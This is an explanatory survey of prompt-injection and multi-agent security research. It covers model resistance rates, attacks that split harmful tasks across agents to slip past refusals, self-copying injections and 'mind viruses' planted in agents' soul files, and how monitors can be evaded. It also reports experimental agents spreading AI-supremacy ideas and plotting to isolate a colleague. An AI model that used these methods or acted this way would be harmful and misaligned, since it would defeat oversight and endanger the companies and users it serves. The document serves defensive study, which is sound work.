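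GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Fake chain-of-thought attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now succeed less than 10% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, the model fails about one-sixth as often as the comparison model, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. Rewarding the defenders for finishing their tasks mattered because an agent could otherwise resist every injection by doing nothing. OpenAI found no loss in the model's ordinary abilities and no tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

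The 0.05% figure is hard to generalise because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and a new attacker can do far better than a familiar one. Gray Swan tested two versions of its automated attacker, Shade, against Opus 5 in 40 test scenarios for coding agents. One version succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts. The other, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 91%. Gray Swan had optimised both versions on those scenarios, which is an advantage most real attackers lack.

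OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). It hopes to find and fix new attacks faster than its adversaries can use them. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place, because the limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow remain unclear. GPT-Red's results came later and are better than "obvious failures" suggests. But training has only made successful injections rarer, and even rare failures add up when many copies are in use.

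### How resistant the newest models are

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 show how much a model's resistance depends on the job. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. All models reasoned in writing before acting. The coding columns use the stronger version of Shade. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions.

| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, with probes | Computer use, no probes | Browser, no extra safeguards |
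|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 13% | 0.07% | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 91% | 18% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 87% | 34% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

No model is the most resistant in every column. Sonnet 5 resists attacks best in the browser, but is much less resistant than Fable 5.1 when operating a computer through its screen. Even when few attempts succeed, a model can still be vulnerable in most scenarios. The stronger attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios, and even with probes switched on it succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of them. In the browser test, Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also check each action before the agent takes it, stopped every attack on the first three models and all but one on Fable 5.

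Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of prompt injections placed directly in the conversation but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through external content. The lower figure matters more for agents that read suppliers' emails, and at that rate about 29 in a thousand such attacks would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. In a separate test of jailbreaks that seek help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures can't rank Claude against GPT.

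A repair protects only the copies that receive it, and old versions can stay in service under a newer model's name. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.1 has a similar arrangement. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8 instead. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

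In the browser test, sessions that switched to an older model made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. However, the two models did not face the same requests, since the safeguards send the older model those that look most like hacking, and the two did about equally well on Gray Swan's benchmark of transferable attacks. Still, an attacker who can trigger the switch may be able to use attacks that the newer model would resist, so the repair is incomplete while the older model still answers some requests.

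## Dividing a task among agents that each see only part of it

A harmful request can get past a model if no copy has to judge the whole request. Suppose an employee asks the company's purchasing system to invent a supplier and pay it $40,000. A single agent would probably refuse. An orchestrator might instead ask one agent to add a name to the supplier register, another to fill in an invoice template and a third to schedule a payment. Each instruction is routine, and an agent that sees only its own can't tell that the supplier doesn't exist, so the payment may go through unless the orchestrator refuses.

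A team could also be safer than a single agent, because every handover gives another agent the chance to notice the harm. If five agents each read the whole request, each independently refused it 75% of the time, and any refusal stopped the job, only about 0.1% of harmful requests would get through, compared with 25% for a single agent. Copies of one model are less independent than this calculation assumes, and the argument fails if the agents see only fragments, because then they aren't judging the same request.

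### One set of requests, thirteen designs

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities by giving the same harmful requests to thirteen designs, from one agent with every tool to a team of five. The attacker was the user who typed the request. The requests included 100 browser tasks (such as phishing and fraud), 160 coding tasks that asked for malware, and 44 desktop tasks (such as forging identity documents). Every agent in a team ran the same model. The main tests used GPT-4o, and some or all were repeated on each of five other models. The prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

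In the simplest teams, an orchestrator plans the job and one executor carries it out. In the specialist teams, each agent has only some of the tools. For example, the browser team of four has separate agents for clicking, filling in text, scrolling and opening pages, while the coding team has a designer, a coder, a reviewer and a tester. The specialists work in a star under an orchestrator, in a chain or in a mesh. In the star, a specialist starts each call with a fresh context containing only its role description and the current instruction.

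The researchers sorted every run into one of four outcomes: a refusal at the planning stage, a refusal after the work had been handed on, some harmful action without finishing the task, or a completed harmful task. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results as percentages of the harmful requests.

| Design | Browser: refused in planning | Browser: completed | Code: refused in planning | Code: refused later | Code: completed | Desktop: completed |
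|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75 | 10 | 84.4 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and single executor | 94 | 5 | 53.1 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 40 | 38 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star, four specialists | 45 | 31 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 53 | 16 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 78 | 7 | 33.1 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

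In the browser, a team with a single executor completed half as many harmful tasks as one agent, but a team with two specialists completed almost four times as many. The specialist teams under an orchestrator were slightly better at harmless browser tasks, finishing 95% to 98% of them versus 93% for one agent, so a company that chose its design by performance on harmless tasks could easily pick one of the riskiest. The mesh completed only 7% of the harmful tasks, but it also finished fewer of the harmless ones (81%).

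For code, every team was riskier than the single agent, and the chain was the riskiest. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order of design, coding, review and testing resembles ordinary engineering, so that a harmful request looks like a normal specification by the time it reaches the later agents. The star was the riskiest of the three topologies for browser tasks and the least risky for code, so a company can't choose a safe topology without knowing the task.

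The coding results also give some support to the idea that more agents mean more chances to refuse. In the star with four specialists, about 74% of the coding requests got past the planning stage, and agents then refused about 43% of those. In the equivalent browser team, agents refused fewer than 4% of the requests that got past planning. This is probably because an agent that has to write part of a piece of malware can often recognise it, while an agent that has to click a button learns very little about why. Even in coding, the later refusals didn't make up for the missing early ones, and the team refused 57.5% of requests overall, compared with 87% for the single agent.

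Across all three environments, GPT-4o completed more harmful tasks as a team than alone in 27 of 36 comparisons. The desktop results are the least informative because GPT-4o completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks either, so some of its low figures there may reflect a lack of skill.

### Why teams refuse less often

The specialists' narrow view can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator receives the user's request word for word, just as a single agent does. Yet GPT-4o refused 75% of browser requests during planning when it worked alone and 45% when it directed four specialists. Hagag and colleagues describe this as a gap in responsibility, in which the orchestrator divides up the task without assessing whether it is harmful and the specialists can't see enough to assess it.

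Results from a design called stepwise support the same conclusion. Its orchestrator gives a single executor one action at a time, so the executor's instructions are about as narrow as a specialist's. But under this design GPT-4o refused 82% of browser requests during planning and completed only 3%. A narrow view is therefore dangerous mainly when the orchestrator has already failed to refuse. It isn't clear why GPT-4o is so much less likely to refuse when it directs several specialists than when it directs one executor step by step.

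If the main problem were that the specialists lack information, sharing information among them should help. Hagag and colleagues tested this by letting every agent see the full history of the others' actions and reasoning. In the browser, the star team's attack success rate was 31% with private memory and 33% with shared memory. Across six combinations of environment and topology, sharing brought a consistent improvement in only one, the coding mesh, where the rate fell from 20.6% to 15.0%. The rate rose in two others, from 17.5% to 23.8% in the coding star and from 13.6% to 18.2% (six tasks to eight) in the desktop mesh. The other three showed no clear effect. All these changes are small enough to be chance, but a large benefit from sharing would probably have shown up.

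Adding agents to check an answer doesn't necessarily reduce refusals. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) reports attack success rates of 17.0% for a single model and 17.6% for a team in which one agent solves the problem and others verify, correct and decide. The rate reached 42.8% only when the solver was a copy without safety training. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

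A company could keep its specialist agents and have a separate model screen each request before planning begins. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities in Multi-Agent Systems through Text-Based Attacks* tested this by placing the strictest of several models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in front of a customer-service team as a filter. The filter let through at most 3 of 50 hostile queries in each trial. A model that only judges requests is less likely to miss the harm in them than one that is also working out how to carry them out.

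### Stronger and weaker models

Some newer models stayed almost as resistant when they worked in teams. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks and 1.2% of the coding tasks in any design. It refused 93% of browser requests in planning both when it worked alone and when it directed four specialists, so not every orchestrator lapses as GPT-4o did. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks. Two weaker models did much worse. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B's rose from 27% to 42%. Even in the mesh, Llama's rate was 36%.

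*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, found a similar contrast between models. In the browser test, attacks on Qwen3-235B succeeded 17% of the time when one agent worked alone and 36% of the time when agents were arranged in a star. Across the four designs tested, the success rate stayed between 0% and 4% for GPT-5.4 and between 0% and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

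Completed tasks don't capture all the harm, however. When an orchestrator gave its executor a detailed list of steps, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the harmful browser tasks but took at least one harmful action in another 25%. A phishing campaign that stops halfway may already have reached some of its victims. GPT-5.4 was also less resistant on the desktop, where it completed five of the 44 harmful tasks alone (11.4%), seven with a single executor (15.9%) and three with four specialists (6.8%). With so few tasks, these differences don't show that any design is better.

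OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all their models in these tests, and their current ones may do better. The results for weaker models still matter because many companies use cheaper models, and anyone can run open ones.

### How reliable the results are

With 100 tasks, chance alone can move a result by several percentage points. The table gives rough 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4o, calculated with the Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages from small samples.

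| Test | Design | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 100 tasks | One agent | 10% | 6–17% |
| | Single executor | 5% | 2–11% |
| | Star, two specialists | 38% | 29–48% |
| | Star, four specialists | 31% | 23–41% |
| | Mesh | 7% | 3–14% |
| Code, 160 tasks | One agent | 9.4% | 6–15% |
| | Star, four specialists | 17.5% | 12–24% |
| | Chain | 42.5% | 35–50% |
| Desktop, 44 tasks | One agent | 4.5% | 1–15% |
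| | Chain | 15.9% | 8–29% |

The increases with browser specialists and in the coding chain are far too large to be chance. The apparent benefits of a single executor and of the mesh could easily be chance, so the browser results are weak evidence that any team is safer than one agent. The coding star result is borderline. In *ORBIT*, a GPT-4o star team completed 11.2% of 160 malware tasks, closer to the single agent's 9.4% than to the earlier 17.5%.

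Scoring errors also add some uncertainty. Language models graded the runs, and Hagag and colleagues corrected the errors they found by hand. A final spot check of a tenth of the remaining logs still disagreed with 7% of the scores. Errors at that rate could obscure the smaller differences between designs, but not a rise from 10% to 38%.

A bigger limitation is that the first study tested no dedicated safeguards. *ORBIT* tested four:

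- a warning added to every agent's instructions;
- a monitor that judges each message or action separately;
- a guardian, which is a monitor that remembers earlier actions;
- a pair of models, one of which summarises outside material so that the other never reads it directly.

Each of them cut the Qwen3-235B star team's success on harmful browser tasks from 36% to between 7% and 10%. The first three also cut the GPT-4o star team's success on the coding tasks from 11.2% to zero. The pair of models lowered it only to 8.8%, probably because summarising removes instructions an outsider planted but not a harmful request from the user.

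The simple warning gave the agents no new information about the request, yet Qwen3-235B's refusals in planning rose from 14% to 83%, which fits the idea of a gap in responsibility. Reminding a team to look for harm seems to restore much of the caution that agents lose when they work as a team. The warning may also have made agents refuse legitimate work. They completed 38% of harmless coding tasks with the warning, down from 48% without it, though with only 50 tasks this could be chance.

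The attacks followed fixed templates, so these results probably overstate how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who adapts to them. A safeguard against one attack can also fail against another. When two agents on a team secretly worked together to insert a vulnerability into code, they succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor, since each agent's changes could look harmless on their own.

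### When the user divides the task

In all the team tests, the orchestrator could refuse because it had the whole request. Users can avoid this check by dividing the task themselves and sending each piece to a separate instance. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real example in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

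*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early demonstration, using two different models to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write the programs but would not include the flaw, while Llama 2 70B would add flaws but rarely wrote a working program. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama added the flaw, the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model exceeded about 3% alone, even with the task divided into the same two steps. This method depended on the models' different strengths, and Claude never had to do anything it was trained to refuse.

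Dividing a harmful task between copies of one model also works if none of the pieces looks harmful. *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (2025) used one agent to divide a forbidden question, another to answer the parts and a third to combine the answers. The method's success rate often exceeded 90%, but on small or old models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B.

Attackers gain most from dividing a task when the model is good at refusing the whole task. Brown and colleagues tested stronger models on 50 harmful and difficult multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, and the best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Using a small open model to split the questions into parts and combine the answers raised it to 45.3%. This figure overstates what the attacker learned, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. o3-mini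 answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly, and dividing the questions raised this only to 82.0%.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the most relevant test for agents that can act. The researchers built 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices or falsifying an audit trail, in a simulated company with working databases, file storage and messaging. Another model divided each task into three to nine pieces, six on average. The researchers sent the pieces to an agent one at a time and cleared its history after each, as if every piece came from a different account. Only the changes the agent had already made to the company's files and databases carried over.

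They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When shown whole tasks, six of the models refused 88% to 96% of them and fully completed at most 2.8%. Once the tasks were divided, these six refused at least one piece in 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks and fully completed 43% to 68%. The seventh, a small open model, was already much more willing, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

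These results suggest that the extra chances to refuse that come with more agents are of little use if each piece contains nothing to object to. Each task gave the model about six chances, and one refusal was enough for the task to count as refused. If refusals were independent, a rate of 16.6% over six pieces would mean that the model refused only about 3% of individual pieces. When the researchers showed the pieces one at a time to three models designed to filter harmful content, the filters labelled about 97% of them harmless.

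GPT-5.4's strong results in the team tests therefore don't show that it would resist this attack. In those tests, GPT-5.4 was both the orchestrator and the specialists, and it usually refused before any specialist had work to do. When the user divides the task, no instance of the model sees the whole task. Even a model that refuses every request it recognises as harmful would give little protection if it can't recognise any of the parts as harmful.

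Attackers still need a capable model to do the work. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the undivided tasks to a small model with its refusals removed. It refused none of them but fully completed none. With the stronger models, most failures on divided tasks came from agent mistakes, and refusals accounted for less than a third of the failures for each of the seven models. Better agents could therefore make the attack more effective, though in this test GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

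### What a defender who sees every piece can do

A defender can look for a pattern across the pieces instead of judging each one separately. Brown and colleagues propose recording each user's recent requests and answers, then checking whether they add up to something harmful. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra do part of this by using context from several conversations.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much the wider view helps monitors, which are separate models that watch for misuse. They used several thousand artificial records of agents at work, some containing a harmful task divided into pieces. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless records. A monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78% of the divided tasks. Three monitors that could draw on the whole conversation so far each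 caught between 93% and 96%.

Those three monitors often raised the alarm at the wrong time. Their first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early, which is better than late if the aim is to stop the attack. But an early alarm gives a human reviewer less evidence, and it can interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong yet.

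A 10% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for a large service. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 95% of them, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms will be real. The provider would need to raise the threshold for an alarm, which would miss more attacks, or add a second check that takes little compute.

All the pieces in this test were in one conversation, and nobody adapted the attack to the monitor. Real attackers can spread the pieces over several accounts or several companies' models, so no single provider has the full record. They can also use an open model on their own computer for the incriminating part, which is the part Llama did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. A provider that sees only the harmless pieces has little reason to act, however good its monitor is.

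The owner of the system under attack may be better able to detect a divided attack than the model's provider. In the tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, the pieces came together in the company's databases and files, no matter which instance had handled them. The purchasing company could therefore check each payment's whole history before any money leaves. A supplier added on Monday, an invoice with no matching delivery and a payment request on Tuesday are suspicious together, even if a different agent handled each one. This check works best for harm that has to pass through the company's records. It can't help when the attacker only wants information, because the pieces then come together on the attacker's own computer.

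## Pressure that passes from one agent to the next

The shared records that help a company spot a divided attack can also carry an attack from one agent to another. Suppose a supplier's email fools the purchasing agent that reads incoming mail, and that agent adds a note to the supplier register that the finance director has approved all of this supplier's invoices. The other nineteen agents see only another agent's note in a file they normally rely on, and they may act on it.

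A direct message can also pass pressure from one agent to another. Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* that agents can't reliably tell an injected instruction from a colleague's legitimate request, because both arrive as text through the same channel. A filter on incoming email can't catch the instruction at this stage, because messages between agents never pass through it.

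An attacker who controls one agent may gain control of others without sending anything more. How far the attack spreads depends on how easily it passes from one agent to another and how quickly agents recover from it.

### A model of infection

In an early demonstration, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents. Each ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text, and had its own name and personality. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album, a store of images from recent chats, and asked the other a question about it. The other agent answered and kept a copy of the image.

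The researchers placed one altered image in one agent's album. The alteration made agents select that image whenever they searched their albums, and made them ask harmful questions or give harmful answers when they saw it. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were infected, although the attacker did nothing after placing the first image.

Gu and colleagues model the spread as epidemiologists model a disease. In their model, p is the share of agents carrying the attack at the start of a round, β is the chance that an infected agent passes it on when it questions a healthy one, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers during the round. In the simulation, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the altered one out of its album.

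N agents form N/2 pairs. A pair has an infected questioner and a healthy answerer with probability p(1 − p), so on average ½Nβp(1 − p) agents catch the attack in a round, while Nγp recover. Dividing by N gives the share infected in the next round:

p(t+1) = p + ½βp(1 − p) − γp

While p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so each round multiplies the infected share by about 1 + ½β − γ. The share grows only if β is greater than 2γ. The 2 is there because only half of the agents ask questions in any round, and only the questioners can infect.

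As the attack spreads, infected agents increasingly meet agents that are already infected. The infected share p stops rising when new infections equal recoveries, which happens when ½β(1 − p) = γ, or p = 1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the infected share grows by a factor of 1.3 per round at first and settles at 75%. If one agent in 1,000 is infected at the start, more than half are infected after about 27 rounds. Size offers little protection, since starting from one agent in a million adds only about 26 rounds. These figures are averages, and a single infected agent may recover before infecting another. With these values, the attack has about a one-in-six chance of dying out by luck.

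If β is 0.1 and γ is still 0.1, the growth factor is 0.95. The infected share shrinks by about 5% a round, so the attack dies out no matter how many agents it starts with.

The equation also shows how mixing models can limit an attack. Suppose the attack can infect only a share s of the agents, because the rest run models that resist it. New infections per round become ½βp(s − p), and the resting level becomes s − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and half of the agents resistant, the attack still spreads but settles at 25% of all agents instead of 75%. With five models in equal numbers, an attack that works on only one of them can reach at most 20% of the agents, which is too few to sustain it. Each extra model gives an attacker another way in, but it can also stop an attack from spreading between agents. This benefit disappears if the same attack works on all five models.

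Defenders can also raise γ by cleaning up infected agents faster. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) had each agent privately rehearse future chats as several characters. A healthy agent picks different images for different characters, while an infected one keeps picking the same image. An agent that failed this test undid the latest additions to its album or, if the infection was older, repeatedly halved the album to find and delete the harmful image. The peak infection rate fell from over 95% to below 5.47%. Earlier defences had released a "cure" image more contagious than the harmful one, but the agents then kept picking the cure.

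### Attacks that fade as they travel

The equation assumes that the attack is as infectious after ten contacts as after one. Ordinary attacks usually aren't, because agents rephrase what they hear. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) simulated towns of agents running Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One hostile agent tried to mislead the rest, for example about which restaurant was best. It attached to its false claim a string of text tuned to make other agents' memory searches return the claim first. But agents that repeated the claim gradually dropped the string, and by about the third retelling the claim no longer had an advantage in memory searches.

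The researchers then built a version with a second string that pushed each agent to repeat the whole text. The table gives the highest percentage of wrong answers the attacker wanted within 150 rounds, averaged over towns where few, half or nearly all of the agents started with the correct information.

| Town | No attack | Ordinary attack | Self-copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, all connected | 15 | 97 | 100 |
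| 20 agents, all connected | 17 | 69 | 91 |
| 100 agents, all connected | 13 | 32 | 85 |
| 20 agents in a line | 13 | 21 | 44 |
| 20 agents in a star | 14 | 20 | 39 |

Adding agents weakened the ordinary attack a great deal, but the self-copying attack much less. Part of this effect may only be delay, since the ordinary attack was still spreading in the connected town of 20 agents when the test ended. In the line and the star, it stopped spreading after about 40 rounds, so limiting who can talk to whom seems a more dependable protection than adding agents. It is also the only protection in the table that kept the self-copying attack below half.

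*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a small example of an attack that didn't spread from one agent to another. An injection in a group chat got one agent to reveal a secret, but the two other agents did not repeat it. Prompts that worked well on one agent were still likely to work on the others, but an attacker would have had to reach each of them directly.

### Ideas that agents choose to spread

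An attack can also spread by persuading each agent that it is worth passing on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it transmit it to others. They tested four: concern for the welfare of AI systems, love of whales, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model, Kimi K2.5, wrote and rewrote the instructions for the first infected agent over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

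In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The infected agent could only send messages, while the other five could also write files, run commands and keep private notes. Just before the end, the researchers warned each agent that its context was about to disappear and let it write down what mattered to it. They counted an agent as infected only if what it wrote then clearly advocated the idea.

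The harmless ideas generally spread in all the models tested, but the harmful ones spread only in some. The idea of AI supremacy infected teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, the idea usually failed to spread beyond that colleague. The researchers had developed it in teams where every agent could message every other, so a version developed for the narrower layout might have spread further.

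Infected Gemini agents stopped their coding work, wrote manifestos and created files to preserve the idea. Agents in only one of 20 trials went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted them. Infected agents often discussed converting or removing colleagues who had not joined. In one exchange, an agent proposed isolating a silent colleague and ignoring everything it sent except an acknowledgement of the new mission. That would penalize refusal, so it comes close to coercion in the strict sense. But the infected agents made this plan among themselves, and it could not change the colleague's decision unless the colleague learned of it.

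### Passing an idea on after a context wipe

Members of a team that works together for an hour can keep reminding each other of an idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could survive without those reminders. They built chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context, keeping only their files. One of these was a "soul" file, which holds an agent's personality and goals and which the software inserts into the system prompt whenever the agent starts running. The agent could rewrite this file itself. Each agent that picked up the idea then met fresh ones, for up to ten steps, or "hops".

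Many ideas changed as they spread. After several hops, for instance, a message about American dominance had become one about depending on the computer's operating system. Agents merged the idea with the helpful personality already in their soul files, and each retelling made it more acceptable to the next agent. The infection rate stayed about as high as before. An attacker who wants a particular payment gains little if the message reaches every agent but no longer mentions the payment.

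The versions that kept their content told each agent to copy part of the text word for word, as the self-copying attack of Men and colleagues did. The researchers also used this method to spread instructions for specific actions, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script.

An agent with the instructions in its soul file passed them on in 55% of meetings. If the instructions were only in some other file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never tried to spread them after waking. For the attack to keep growing, each infected agent must infect more than one other on average, so an agent with the instructions in its soul file needs to meet at least two others, and an agent with them elsewhere needs to meet about six. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) similarly finds that where stored text enters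 an agent's context determines how useful it is to an attacker. A purchasing company could therefore let agents write notes but not edit their own standing instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions. Even when the researchers put them in its soul file, it deleted them and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding teams. A model's resistance to a harmful ideology is therefore a poor guide to whether it will pass on an instruction that looks like routine maintenance. The researchers had developed these instructions against Haiku, which may partly explain its result.

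Agents with an empty soul file were the easiest to infect. Those with coding tasks spread the instructions less, mainly because they became absorbed in the work and forgot. Agents were also harder to infect when the conversation was described as social media, apparently because they trusted strangers' messages less. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their usual method produced no successful mind virus. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence that any had spread very well.

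### How much a warning helps

A short paragraph in the default soul file warning about self-spreading patterns of thought gave agents near-total protection. It still worked when the researchers tried to develop new versions of the attack to get past it. In many cases the protected agent persuaded the infected one to remove the instructions from its own soul file. In the equation, the warning both lowered β and raised γ.

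*AgentWorm* (2026) was less encouraging. It tested added safety instructions on four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and found them useful as one layer of defence but neither sufficient nor reliable alone. One difficulty is that the attack can end up in the agent's own configuration file, which the agent trusts by default, so a warning about outside content does little there. The two results are compatible if a warning mainly protects agents that have not yet been compromised.

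The order of events therefore matters. An owner who warns every agent at the start may prevent an outbreak, but one who waits may have to reset most of the infected agents at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that any infected agents left behind could reinfect the cleaned ones. The equation also allows for this, because it treats a recovered agent as no safer than one that was never infected.

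The research on mind viruses describes them as a real but limited risk at present. Developing one takes effort, success with one model may not carry over to another, and an attacker often has an easier option. If all the agents share one machine, for example, capturing a single agent may give access to everything. Spreading a virus from agent to agent becomes worthwhile for an attacker when the agent with the valuable permissions is several steps from the outside world. The experiments were also fairly artificial, with agents that started in nearly empty workspaces and had time to talk. Long-running agents with more history could be easier or harder to infect.

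### Injections that copy themselves

Researchers had shown self-copying prompts in AI applications well before these experiments. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* traces the idea to Morris II, which spread between applications such as email assistants, and to Prompt Infection, which spread through direct messages between models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found that such prompts worked on its GPT models.

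According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI discovered self-replicating prompt injections in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI had given GPT-Red the extra goal of making the model repeat the injection where others could read it. In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session. Hidden text in the email led the agent to reply in Spanish and include the entire original message, so the reply also contained the hidden text.

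In a second case, a false system warning in a dataset led a model to delete the report it was writing and copy the attack into a file. In a third, a series of Slack messages gradually drew the agent away from the user's task until it forwarded the injection to a colleague. The vulnerable model in the first two cases was based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, but in the third it was GPT-5.5, so the weakness was not limited to small models.

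OpenAI has seen no such attack outside its training environments and, according to Cross (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, observed no effects beyond simulated tool use. An injection keeps spreading only if the agents that receive copies also obey it. If agents copy an injection every time they obey it, and one in ten agents obeys, each infected agent would have to reach more than ten others for the attack to grow. A company-wide channel has that many readers, though an ordinary email thread may not.

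OpenAI now includes self-copying as an attacker's goal in training and expects future models to resist it better. Cross reports that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write or send anything. The two approaches complement each other because training makes an agent less likely to obey the attack, while limits on sending reduce how many other agents it can pass the attack to.

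### Containing a captured agent

Paul and Nandy measured several such limits together. They built a six-agent system for analysing company filings, with an orchestrator and five specialists that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They tested it against 14 kinds of injection, each in 50 versions. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

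With only written instructions to reject unauthorised requests, 31.2% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then added four defences:

- a cryptographic signature on every message, with a record of where its content came from;
- checks at each agent's boundary for instructions in what should be data;
- narrow permissions, so that each agent can use only the tools its role needs;
- a monitor that looks for unusual patterns of communication.

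The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by entry point. "Coordination" attacks used one captured agent to disrupt how the orchestrator assigned or combined work.

| Defence | User's input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Boundary checks | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
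| Narrow permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Monitor | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

No single defence worked well in every column of the table. Paul and Nandy report that the defences together reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%, although the figures in the table's bottom row average only about 3.2%. The defences added less than a quarter of a second to a job that took about five seconds.

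The large effect of signatures should be treated with some caution, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message. This stops an outsider from impersonating an agent, but a captured agent with its own key can still sign a harmful message correctly. The record of origin may help if it shows the receiving agent that a request began in a supplier's email. Oddly, the boundary checks did nothing against messages between agents, even though they inspect those messages too.

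The test used three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and took the highest attack success rate among them, so the starting figures are pessimistic for current systems. But the attacks were fixed in advance, which favours the defences. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

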